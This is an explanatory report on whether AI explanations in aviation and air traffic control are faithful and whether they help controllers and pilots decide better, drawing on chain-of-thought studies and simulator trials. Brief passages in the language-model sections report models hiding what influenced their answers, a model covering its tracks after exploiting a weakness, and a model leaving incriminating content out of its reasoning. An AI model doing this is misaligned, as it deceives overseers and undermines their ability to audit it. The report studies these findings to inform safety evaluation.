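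*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the predictions of an AI weather model, uses both randomisation and deletion tests and keeps the results separate. Randomisation measures how sensitive an explanation is to the learned weights, and deletion measures how faithful it is to the relation between inputs and outputs. The paper applies the tests to a hurricane, 50 random predictions and the 50 predictions with the largest errors. Aviation developers would benefit from also testing explanations of their models' largest errors, because an explanation that is faithful only when the model is right will not help anyone find the model's mistakes.

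Agreement between several methods is weak evidence that their explanations match what the model did. If *x* and *y* are both 0.1 and the baseline is zero, saliency, LIME and SHAP all give *x* five times the weight of *y* when they explain the best score. They agree because they all measure the same slopes, and they all mislead a controller who wants to know about the turn. Disagreement is more useful to developers because it means that the methods measure different things or that one of them is failing.

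Tests of whether an explanation matches the model also need checking. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) examined methods that describe a network's output in terms of concepts people recognise. The researchers used different measures to score a perfect explanation and deliberately randomised versions of it. Only one measure, SURF, reliably gave the randomised versions worse scores. The researchers then compared leading explanation methods on three tasks and found them unfaithful.

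### When a language model gives its own reasons

Language models, which learn from text to produce text, can describe their reasoning in plain English. Many write a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. But they generate these steps the same way as any other text, so the steps can be plausible and still leave out what drove the answer.

To test whether a model's explanation matches what it did, researchers usually ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint added, for example that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in such tests by Chen and colleagues in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

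Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, they acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The models acknowledged the hint least often, 35.5% of the time, when it was a supposed earlier answer.

That result matters for a cockpit assistant, which may process its own earlier advice along with new data. Say an assistant recommended Pittsburgh 20 minutes ago, and the weather there has since worsened. It might recommend Pittsburgh again because it did so before, but give the long runway as its reason.

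Models can also omit an influence that leads to a good answer. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Many models write long notes before a much shorter visible answer, and a busy crew would read only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the notes with the answers in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint.

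| Where words about the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Notes and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Notes only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the best rate in *Lie to Me*, at 89.9%. But in 92.5% of its cases here, its notes contained words about the hint but its visible answer did not. Someone who read only its answers would rarely have learned that the hint had influenced it.

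These percentages are rough. For the second study, Young searched for keywords such as "professor" or "pattern", which a model may use without admitting that the hint affected it. Three ways of scoring the cases from *Lie to Me* gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and Young reports that the choice of method can shift a result by up to 30 points. The figures are precise enough to show that omissions are common, but not to rank two similar models.

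Even when the reasoning mentions a factor, that factor may not have driven the answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested this in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* with puzzles about invented words. A model had to follow two to six links and write down each one. They then replaced the network's internal numbers at one written step with those from a run in which that step named a different word. If the final answer changed to the one the different word implied, the step had driven the answer.

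This happened for 76.9% of the steps in Qwen3-4B, a small model with about four billion weights. The method may account for part of the shortfall, because changing the original fact in the same way altered the answer as predicted in only 83% of cases. In the even smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the figure was 54.8% overall, falling from 68.4% for puzzles with two links to 29.7% for those with six.

When the researchers edited the written step in Qwen3-4B's reasoning, the answer changed as predicted in 88.2% of cases. A developer who tests an assistant only by editing its text may therefore overestimate how much its reasoning affects its answers. The gap between the two tests was widest, at about 20 points, on the easiest puzzles, where people are most likely to trust a fluent solution.

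None of these studies tested today's leading models, but a more capable model's reasoning is not necessarily more revealing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The report calls for ways to check models beyond reading their chains of thought.

### What "traceable" could mean in the cockpit

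FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit aid from Kairós Aeroespacial, is named after a decision procedure that pilots already use: facts, options, risks, decision, execution and check. Ryan reports that the company intends the software to let the crew trace its reasoning. In its investor pitch, *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, the company promises "consistent, auditable decisions". The pitch mentions validation in an Airbus A350 simulator but includes no test results and does not identify the kind of model the aid uses.

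In September 2026, FOR-DEC AI was one of ten finalists in EASA's first "AI Olympics". Developers entered by questionnaire, and EASA considered only the first 50 entries. A place in the final is therefore not evidence that the aid's explanations match what the model did.

The design of FOR-DEC AI determines whether the findings about language models apply to it. If conventional software calculates fuel and landing distance and then ranks airports by fixed rules, a log of those steps is a faithful explanation. Agents that are readable by design have the same advantage. Procter and colleagues describe controllers who could see which aircraft Hawk had treated as relevant and noticed that it was too cautious about one aircraft catching up with another at only 12 knots. At that speed, closing a gap of five miles takes 25 minutes.

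If a language model fills in the six headings, the text will be organised, but the risks it describes may not have influenced the decision. It would be safer to have conventional software rank the airports and to use a language model only to put the results into words. Engineers could then compare each sentence with the calculation behind it.

"Traceable" and "auditable" may also mean only that the system records what it displayed. Such a record would not explain the system's choices.

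Before buying, an airline could ask the maker to test the aid's explanations in several hundred simulated diversions. The maker would change the facts that the aid had called decisive. It would also change things the aid had not mentioned, such as the order of the airports on the list, the captain's stated preference or the aid's earlier advice, and check that the ranking stayed the same. If 300 independent trials produced no mismatch, the maker could claim with 95% confidence that the explanations mislead in fewer than one in 100 cases of that kind.

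### Reading the numbers inside a model

Researchers also look for a model's reasons in its *activations*, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. One recent tool, the natural language autoencoder, uses two language models. The first describes a set of activations in English, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate.

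*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that developers commonly use natural language autoencoders to audit models before release. In one audit, a model exploited a weakness and then cleaned up afterwards, and the tool's descriptions characterised the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. If such a tool worked reliably on a cockpit assistant, it could reveal an influence that the assistant's written reasons leave out.

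But a description can support a good reconstruction and still contain mistakes. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) cites a finding that these descriptions include false claims about the text the model was processing, and that further training does not make such claims less frequent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a related problem with earlier tools that label parts of a network. A label may do well in tests because it captures something that merely accompanies the real cause, and then fail when the data change.

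Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools help to identify causes in *Would this change your answer?* They looked for odd behaviour in language models' responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find its cause. For example, one model misdescribed what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 attempts because two parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

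The researchers then had another AI system predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. It worked either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' outputs usually described both the misleading feature and the behaviour, but the autoencoders' descriptions stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where it did.

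Tools of this kind had done better in earlier studies, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk. A planted quirk tends to appear in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation. But the cause of an ordinary mistake is already in the prompt, and it is difficult to tell which part mattered. A wrong ranking of diversion airports would usually be an ordinary mistake.

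Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Neither model had an advantage in predicting its own behaviour. On this evidence, an assistant's account of its own reasons deserves no more trust than an account from another program with equally good information.

The tools in this comparison could only read activations. Changing activations, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did, gives stronger evidence because researchers can see how the change affects the answer. For now, researchers can read activations to find possible causes that nobody had considered, and change them to test whether a stated step matters. These studies used general language models, and none shows that either technique works on an aviation system.

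### Debugging, certification and live use

Engineers can answer many questions about an aviation model by changing an input and running the model again, without reading its activations. How useful the other methods are depends largely on whether the people using them have the time and access to rerun the model this way.

| Method | Debugging | Certification | Live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, LIME and SHAP | Good for suggesting causes to test | Only alongside results of those tests | Not suitable |
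| Counterfactuals | Good | Good for the cases tested, or for a whole range if a solver can prove them | Promising, if the system checks each one |
| Reward decomposition | Good for finding badly chosen rewards | Shows which goal prevailed, not whether the predictions are right | Possible for short summaries |
| Fitted decision trees | Good for an overview | Only with a list of disagreements | Only while tree and network agree |
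| A language model's stated reasons | A source of hypotheses | Not sufficient | Only for facts the crew or software can check |
| Descriptions of activations | A source of hypotheses | Not yet | Not suitable |

A fitted tree is more useful to certifiers than explanations of single decisions, but only to the extent that it matches the network. If it matches almost everywhere and performs well on its own, the developers could install the tree instead of the network, and would then not need to show that the two agree.

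During a flight, the system should show pilots and controllers only statements that software has already checked. Some are facts, such as the crosswind at Pittsburgh and the age of the forecast. Others can be counterfactuals. If one run of the model takes a thousandth of a second, a program can try 200 crosswinds in a fifth of a second and then report that Buffalo would rank first if the crosswind at Pittsburgh exceeded 25 knots. This would give the captain a true statement about the model, though it might not improve the captain's decision. The message would need to make clear that everything else stays the same, because a weaker crosswind together with a closed runway might also put Buffalo first.

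## Whether explanations help controllers and pilots decide better

A true explanation can fail to improve an operator's decisions. To test whether it helps, researchers have to separate four outcomes that many studies merge: whether operators like the display; whether they understand from it why the tool suggests, for example, a left turn; whether they come to rely on the tool about as much as its reliability justifies (calibrated trust); and whether they decide better, by accepting more of the good advice and rejecting more of the bad in the time they have.

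One of these outcomes can improve while another gets worse. Controllers shown an attractive map might accept every suggestion, including the dangerous ones. A cautious controller who reads a plain note that following the tool's advice will bring two aircraft within six miles of each other might like the advice less but judge it better. Researchers often treat a higher acceptance rate as a success, although a lower rate is an improvement when the advice is bad.

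### How much time there is to explain

A pilot has five seconds to begin responding to a TCAS advisory, enough time to read about 20 words, so any explanation has to come in training or after the manoeuvre.

Crews have more time to respond when a system predicts a conflict earlier. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) describes a system that advises the crews of surrounding aircraft, ideally at least 35 seconds before a predicted conflict, so that they can interpret, accept and carry out the manoeuvre. In tests, 93.5% of its advice met that target. Thirty-five seconds is enough time to give one short reason, such as where the other aircraft is, but not to have a discussion.

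Controllers usually have minutes to decide, but they divide that time among all the aircraft in the sector. A team in the European project HAIKU has designed layered explanations for them. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for the control tower at Alicante, Spain, that recommends the order in which aircraft should use the single runway. The team started from a six-layer scheme for military command displays, in which the deepest layer takes more than an hour to absorb. After a session with controllers, they reduced it to four layers.

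| Layer | What the controller sees | When | Time to take it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An overview of expected arrivals and departures | Before and during work | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | The new order and the main reason for the change | During work | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data and steps behind the change | During work, on request | Under a minute |
| 4 | A log of every change in the session | Afterwards | 1 to 5 minutes |

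If the order changes ten times in a busy hour, reading layer 2 each time takes less than two minutes in total, while reading layer 3 could take nearly ten minutes, which a tower controller can hardly spare. The layers are a practical way to meet EASA's requirement that explanations suit the time available.

Layer 2 is short because it leaves out a good deal. A typical message gives the time at which an aircraft should use the runway and names the aircraft it has overtaken. The controller learns what changed, but may have to open layer 3 to learn why, for example that an arriving aircraft had slowed down. The team had tried the design only in early sessions with simple prototypes and planned a fuller validation for the end of 2025. The times in the table are therefore design targets, and the early sessions do not show that controllers choose better sequences with the explanations than without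 them.

Flow managers have hours or even a day to decide, but they do not necessarily want long explanations either. TAPAS, a project in Europe's air traffic research programme SESAR, tested a learned planning tool with staff of ENAIRE, the Spanish air traffic service. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues describe a three-day exercise based on some of Madrid's busiest days in 2019. The managers planned one day ahead, using a tool that looked for sectors with too much traffic and relieved them by delaying flights on the ground. For each flight, a decision tree that imitated the learned model gave reasons for the delay and for choosing differently.

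The managers found the tool useful and thought it helped them keep track of the situation. But they considered some explanations obscure and had no use for a step-by-step record of how the tool reached its solution. They wanted to see what a plan would do to each sector, how much delay it would save and how many flights it would affect. These are consequences of the plan, whereas the decision tree described the choice made for a single flight. The consequences are probably more useful to someone who has to approve the whole plan, as long as the forecast behind them is sound.

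### When controllers see more of the reasoning

The most carefully controlled of the SESAR experiments is MAHALO, which Westin, Borst and colleagues describe in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Thirty-four controllers in Italy and Sweden each solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, in 18 short runs, they supervised an AI agent that detected conflicts and suggested turns. The researchers excluded two participants because of faulty data, which left 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

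The researchers varied how closely the advice matched each controller's own style. The advice followed either the controller's earlier solutions, the group's typical solution, or a program that optimised the turn regardless of anyone's habits. They also varied how much the screen showed. The simplest version showed only the suggested heading. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the third also explained in words what separation the advice aimed for.

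The team measured whether controllers accepted or changed the advice, how fast they responded and how far they altered the planned separation. Controllers also rated their agreement, understanding and workload, and how similar the advice was to their own solution. Showing more of the reasoning had no significant overall effect on any of these measures, though responses tended to be less favourable when controllers saw more.

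Westin and colleagues suggest a sensible reason, which is that controllers could compare the target separation with the margin they preferred once it was on the screen. In one Italian scenario, the optimised advice aimed to keep the aircraft 7.7 nautical miles apart. With the fullest display, controllers who usually kept aircraft about that far apart typically left the separation alone, while the others changed it by a median of 2.6 miles. The explanation may therefore have served its purpose by showing controllers that they disagreed with the advice. It is unclear whether their decisions improved, because margins of eight and ten miles are both safe, and none of the three kinds of advice was designed to be wrong.

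The lack of an overall effect is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. With 18 people, a simple comparison of two displays has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations.

Controllers did not always agree most with advice in their own style either. In one Italian scenario they agreed most with the optimised advice, and in one Swedish scenario they agreed with it least. Many controllers had solved the same conflict in different ways, so there was often no consistent style to copy. In an earlier project, MUFASA, Hilburn and colleagues disguised replays of 16 controllers' own solutions as automated advice. The controllers accepted these more often and faster than other advice, which shows how much acceptance can depend on familiarity.

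A third SESAR project, ARTIMATION, compared ways of presenting the same kind of solution. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, reports on 21 participants in Toulouse. Eleven were experts, mostly instructors, and ten were students about to finish their training. An optimising program proposed new routes for aircraft in conflict. The plain display showed the routes, the instructions to give and how close the aircraft would come to each other. A heat map added green areas where each aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would meet another. A storyboard showed the solution in steps, along with an alternative and what to do if the controller acted late.

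For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one of the displays for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they would use and answered questions. All 11 experts preferred the plain display because it was simple and let them decide faster. Participants overall also rated the plain display easier to understand than the storyboard. Trust did not differ significantly between displays, although students trusted the advice more than experts did.

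These ratings measure how well people felt they understood the tool, which is easier to achieve than being able to predict what it will do next. The results on work performance are also based on whether participants thought the tool would make them faster or more accurate. In interviews, most saw little use for the advice when only two aircraft were in conflict. They thought it might help with three or more, but they would then have the least time to study a heat map. They saw more value in using the fuller displays for training.

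Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, reach a more favourable conclusion about the heat map, apparently from the same 21 people. Brain recordings indicated a lower mental workload with the heat map than with the plain display, and the researchers report that participants were more willing to use it. They measured willingness by combining participants' answers on whether they liked the interface and whether they would use it in future. The earlier paper combined answers to the same two questions but found the plain display significantly more acceptable. The later result is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), so it is unclear which display people liked better. The heat map made no significant difference to how participants thought the tool would affect their work (*p* = 0.62). A lower workload might free attention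 for other aircraft, but researchers would have to test that separately.

### Controllers think aloud about Hawk and Falcon

Questionnaires show little about how an explanation helps, so in a study for Project Bluebird, Procter and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud as they watched Hawk, which follows rules, and Falcon, which optimises plans for many aircraft together.

When controllers selected an aircraft, coloured circles marked the others that the agent treated as relevant, meaning that they limited what the selected aircraft could safely and efficiently do. Lines showed the paths that Falcon planned. Hawk does not plan beyond its next clearance, so controllers had to use a scrolling list of its recent clearances to judge whether it was behaving consistently. The researchers chose these displays after discussions with controllers, who already think in terms of relevant traffic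 and plans.

Seeing the relevant aircraft helped the controllers diagnose mistakes, such as Hawk being too cautious about an aircraft catching up at only 12 knots. Without the circles, they would have seen only an odd instruction. A developer could then change the rule for closing speeds, and a controller could learn to discount similar warnings.

Even with the display, the controllers could not work out why Hawk kept directing one aircraft by headings after a competent controller would have let it return to its own route. Marking relevant traffic shows what an agent is reacting to, but it does little to explain why the agent didn't give an instruction it should have.

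Falcon's plans answered more questions but were harder to follow. One controller said that Hawk immediately showed what was relevant, while Falcon also showed its plans for all the other flights: "it is a lot to interpret". In a live sector, the controller would have to interpret the plans while talking to pilots.

The controllers' trust depended on how well the agents controlled traffic. When an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, one controller said, "you become a lot more negative towards it", and became more so as the agent repeated the mistake. Trust seems to have moved in the right direction here, since both agents had also fallen short in NATS's trainee examination. But Procter and colleagues found that controllers may distrust even a transparent and safe agent if it does not meet their standards of good controlling. That could lead them to reject a safe solution just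 because it is unfamiliar.

The study gives good evidence that the displays can support understanding, and some evidence about trust. The controllers watched a simulation and did not have to accept or reject anything, so the study does not show whether the displays would have improved their decisions. It also had no comparison group that watched the agents without the displays.

### How controllers learn when to doubt a tool

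Controllers already learn how far to trust tools that give them no reasons. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed work in two British operations rooms and talked with 12 controllers for about an hour each. One controller recalled that at least half the potential conflicts a tool flagged were not real conflicts, and that the skill lay in "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another considered a tool right about 90% of the time and had learned where to be careful.

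Procter and Rouncefield call these learned boundaries *trust contours*. A controller may rely on a tool for level aircraft but check it for climbing aircraft. Controllers also share what they learn with their *watch*, the team that works the same shifts, so different watches come to use the same tool differently.

*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) lists ways controllers check their tools. Controllers remember cases in which a tool has misled them or a colleague, draw on what they know about how the tool works, and compare it with other tools. They are also trained never to rely on tools alone. They learn most of this before they have to make a decision, and none of it requires the tool to give a reason with each warning.

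The displays in the Bluebird study could speed up this learning. A controller might need 20 false alarms to guess that a tool ignores closing speed, but only one or two if the screen shows which aircraft caused them.

Experience is much less helpful for rare failures. If a tool gives bad advice once in 10,000 suggestions and a controller receives 50 suggestions per shift, the controller will meet one bad suggestion every 200 shifts on average. A watch of 20 controllers who share their experiences will together meet one about every ten shifts, but they can learn from it only if somebody recognises it. Retraining a learned model could also move its weak spots, leaving controllers with outdated knowledge of where to be careful.

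The TAPAS researchers also considered experience more important than explanation. In a second three-day exercise, controllers used a tool that detected conflicts up to ten minutes ahead in two sectors above Madrid. It had no separate explanation program. A table showed the aircraft involved, the time to the conflict, how close the aircraft would come and a ranking of possible clearances. The controllers understood this information quickly and thought it sufficient. They wanted to see only one solution by default, with the option to ask for more.

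Valle and colleagues conclude that users need trust in a system rather than explanations of it, and that this trust grows mainly through use. The flow managers gave the example of CASA, a Eurocontrol program that assigns delays. It is a black box to them, but it solves the problem and they rely on it.

A page from the SESAR Joint Undertaking nevertheless states that the project's flow exercise helped to confirm explainability as a key element in developing trust. Cordero, who coordinated the project, says in *Explainability and Trust* that trust matters more than explanations during operations, but that developers have to build it beforehand through explanations in certification and training. That view is plausible, would reconcile the two conclusions, and fits what the ARTIMATION participants said about training. However, the TAPAS exercises compared levels of automation, not amounts of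 explanation, so they cannot show how much the explanations contributed to trust.

All these checks also depend on the controller's own skill. Controllers in Britain must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their qualification for a sector. Procter and Rouncefield warn that controllers who only supervise an agent may get out of practice, and participants in TAPAS and ARTIMATION raised the same concern. A controller who has forgotten why a slow catch-up is harmless would gain little from seeing that Hawk had reacted to one.

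### What pilots want from a cockpit assistant

The evidence on pilots comes from interviews. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed in depth three test pilots and a former airline pilot, who had flown an average of 9,230 hours. The pilots wanted an assistant to give reasons, especially when its advice differed from what they expected. But they worried more that it would fail in complicated situations and add to their work when they were busiest, for example by giving alerts that no longer fitted a changed plan.

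One pilot described how instruments avoid the need for explanation, since the pilot checks only that the hydraulic pressure needle is in the green range and doesn't think about whether 270 bar is correct. A diversion aid could similarly leave out most of its reasons and mark the one fact the crew would not expect, such as a runway that closed ten minutes ago. This would save time, but it would not help when the crew and the aid are making the same mistake, because nothing would then seem unexpected.

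Kirwan argues in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) that pilots cannot follow an AI system's reasoning unless the system explains it, however much theoretical training they have had. Kirwan adds that pilots will reject the system's advice unless they come to trust it. The flow managers' reliance on CASA shows that people can trust a system whose reasoning they cannot follow. But the flow managers had years of results to judge it by and plenty of time to correct a bad plan, while a crew using a new assistant in an emergency would have neither.

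### Can an explanation make wrong advice more persuasive?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves. An operator may follow wrong advice despite signs that it is wrong, or overlook a problem because the tool did not point it out. A related danger is complacency, where people stop checking the original data. *Heading Toward Trusted ATCO-AI Systems* (Zhong, Goh and Woo) reports that operators look at the original data less often when they have automation, and even less often when it is more reliable. A more reliable tool may therefore leave people less prepared for its rare mistakes.

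People can also trust a tool too little. Zhong and colleagues cite a simulation by Metzger and Parasuraman in which trust in a conflict-detection aid was not high even though the aid was always right. An explanation that raised trust would have helped there, but it would do harm where people already trust a tool too much.

There is evidence of this harm outside aviation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review for the US military, cites studies in which explanations led people to rely too much on automation, even when the explanations contained no meaningful new information. It also describes how people may trust an adviser that talks "like a pilot", regardless of what it says. A cockpit assistant that arranges its text under the headings of a familiar procedure could gain undeserved trust in the same way.

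The same review describes an experiment with the opposite result, in which Mercado and colleagues tested an AI agent that recommended plans for unmanned vehicles. When the display added the agent's reasoning, people accepted good recommendations 11% more often and rejected bad ones 12% more often. When it also showed the agent's uncertainty, correct acceptance rose by another 2% and correct rejection by 14%. This result comes closest in this area to showing better decisions, because the researchers counted both correct acceptances and correct rejections.

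These findings are compatible if an explanation's effect depends on its content. Telling people that a plan is "the best overall solution" reassures them but gives them nothing to check, whereas telling them that the plan assumes good visibility lets them compare that assumption with what they see out of the window.

The evidence from controllers does not show that explanations make wrong advice more persuasive. In MAHALO, people tended to respond less favourably when they were shown more explanation, but the experiment was unlikely to detect the problem because it did not set out to give wrong advice. In TAPAS, controllers tended to accept solutions they disagreed with as long as these resolved the conflict. That is reasonable, although it could become a habit that lets a bad solution through. The TAPAS researchers also made the tool malfunction while it was carrying out its own decisions,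 and in every run the controllers noticed and took over. The researchers had expected this because the participants were well trained, and people testing a prototype for three days are also likely to be looking for faults.

Students may be at greater risk. In ARTIMATION, experts tended to treat their own solution as the default, while students gave the tool's proposal equal weight and more often doubted their own when the two differed. The people who say they like an explanation most may therefore be the least able to catch its mistakes.

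Acceptance alone is a poor measure, as a simple example shows. Suppose 990 of 1,000 suggestions are good and ten are bad. Without explanations, controllers accept 80% of the good ones and two of the bad ones. With explanations, they accept 95% of the good ones and five of the bad ones. Acceptance rises from 79% to 95%, and controllers reject about 148 fewer good suggestions but accept three more bad ones. The explanations are worth having only if accepting a bad suggestion is less than about 50 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. In air traffic control the ratio is probably far higher, because rejecting a good suggestion usually wastes a little fuel or effort, while accepting a bad one could lead to a collision.

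### What a decisive trial would measure

Researchers could settle the question with the kind of trial that EASA could ask of applicants, in which working controllers receive both good and bad advice. But comparing a group that gets explanations with one that doesn't would not be enough.

| Condition | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| No tool | Whether the advice helps at all |
| Advice alone | How people judge advice without reasons |
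| Advice with an empty sentence, such as "this is the best overall solution" | How much reassurance alone changes decisions |
| Advice with a true, specific explanation | How much the content adds |

If the specific explanation and the empty sentence increased acceptance of bad advice by the same amount, the explanation's content would not be protecting people. If only the empty sentence had this effect, regulators would have good reason to require explanations that operators can check.

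The trial would have to be long because bad advice would have to be rare; people who meet it every few minutes stay alert. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance of bad advice from 20% to 10%, researchers need about 200 bad suggestions in each condition with advice. If one suggestion in 50 is bad, they need 10,000 suggestions per condition. Forty controllers who each receive 20 suggestions an hour would need 12.5 hours per condition, or about 50 hours each for all four, whereas MAHALO's participants were available for three hours. Even 50 hours may be too few, because one person's responses tend to be similar and so provide less information than the same number of responses from different people.

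Researchers could test calibrated trust directly by making the tool right 99% of the time in ordinary weather and 80% near storms. Controllers with well-calibrated trust would check it more often near storms. Asking them to rate their trust from one to five could not show this, since a controller might give a four in both conditions.

The trial should also cover the whole sector, because an explanation may improve one decision but worsen another. A controller who spends 20 seconds reading why two aircraft should turn might miss a third that has begun to climb. Researchers should record losses of separation anywhere in the sector, late instructions and the time spent looking away from the radar. In TAPAS, the controllers found the tool more useful after the researchers moved it from a second screen onto the radar display.

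For flow managers, the researchers could replay past days and compare the delays and overloaded sectors each plan produces. For TCAS, where pilots have no time to read anything, the researchers could vary only what pilots learn beforehand and measure how quickly and correctly the pilots respond.

Researchers could run a similar comparison with controllers. One group would see explanations only during training, while another would also see them at work. If the first group rejected just as much bad advice as the second, designers could keep the live display as plain as the experts in Toulouse wanted it.
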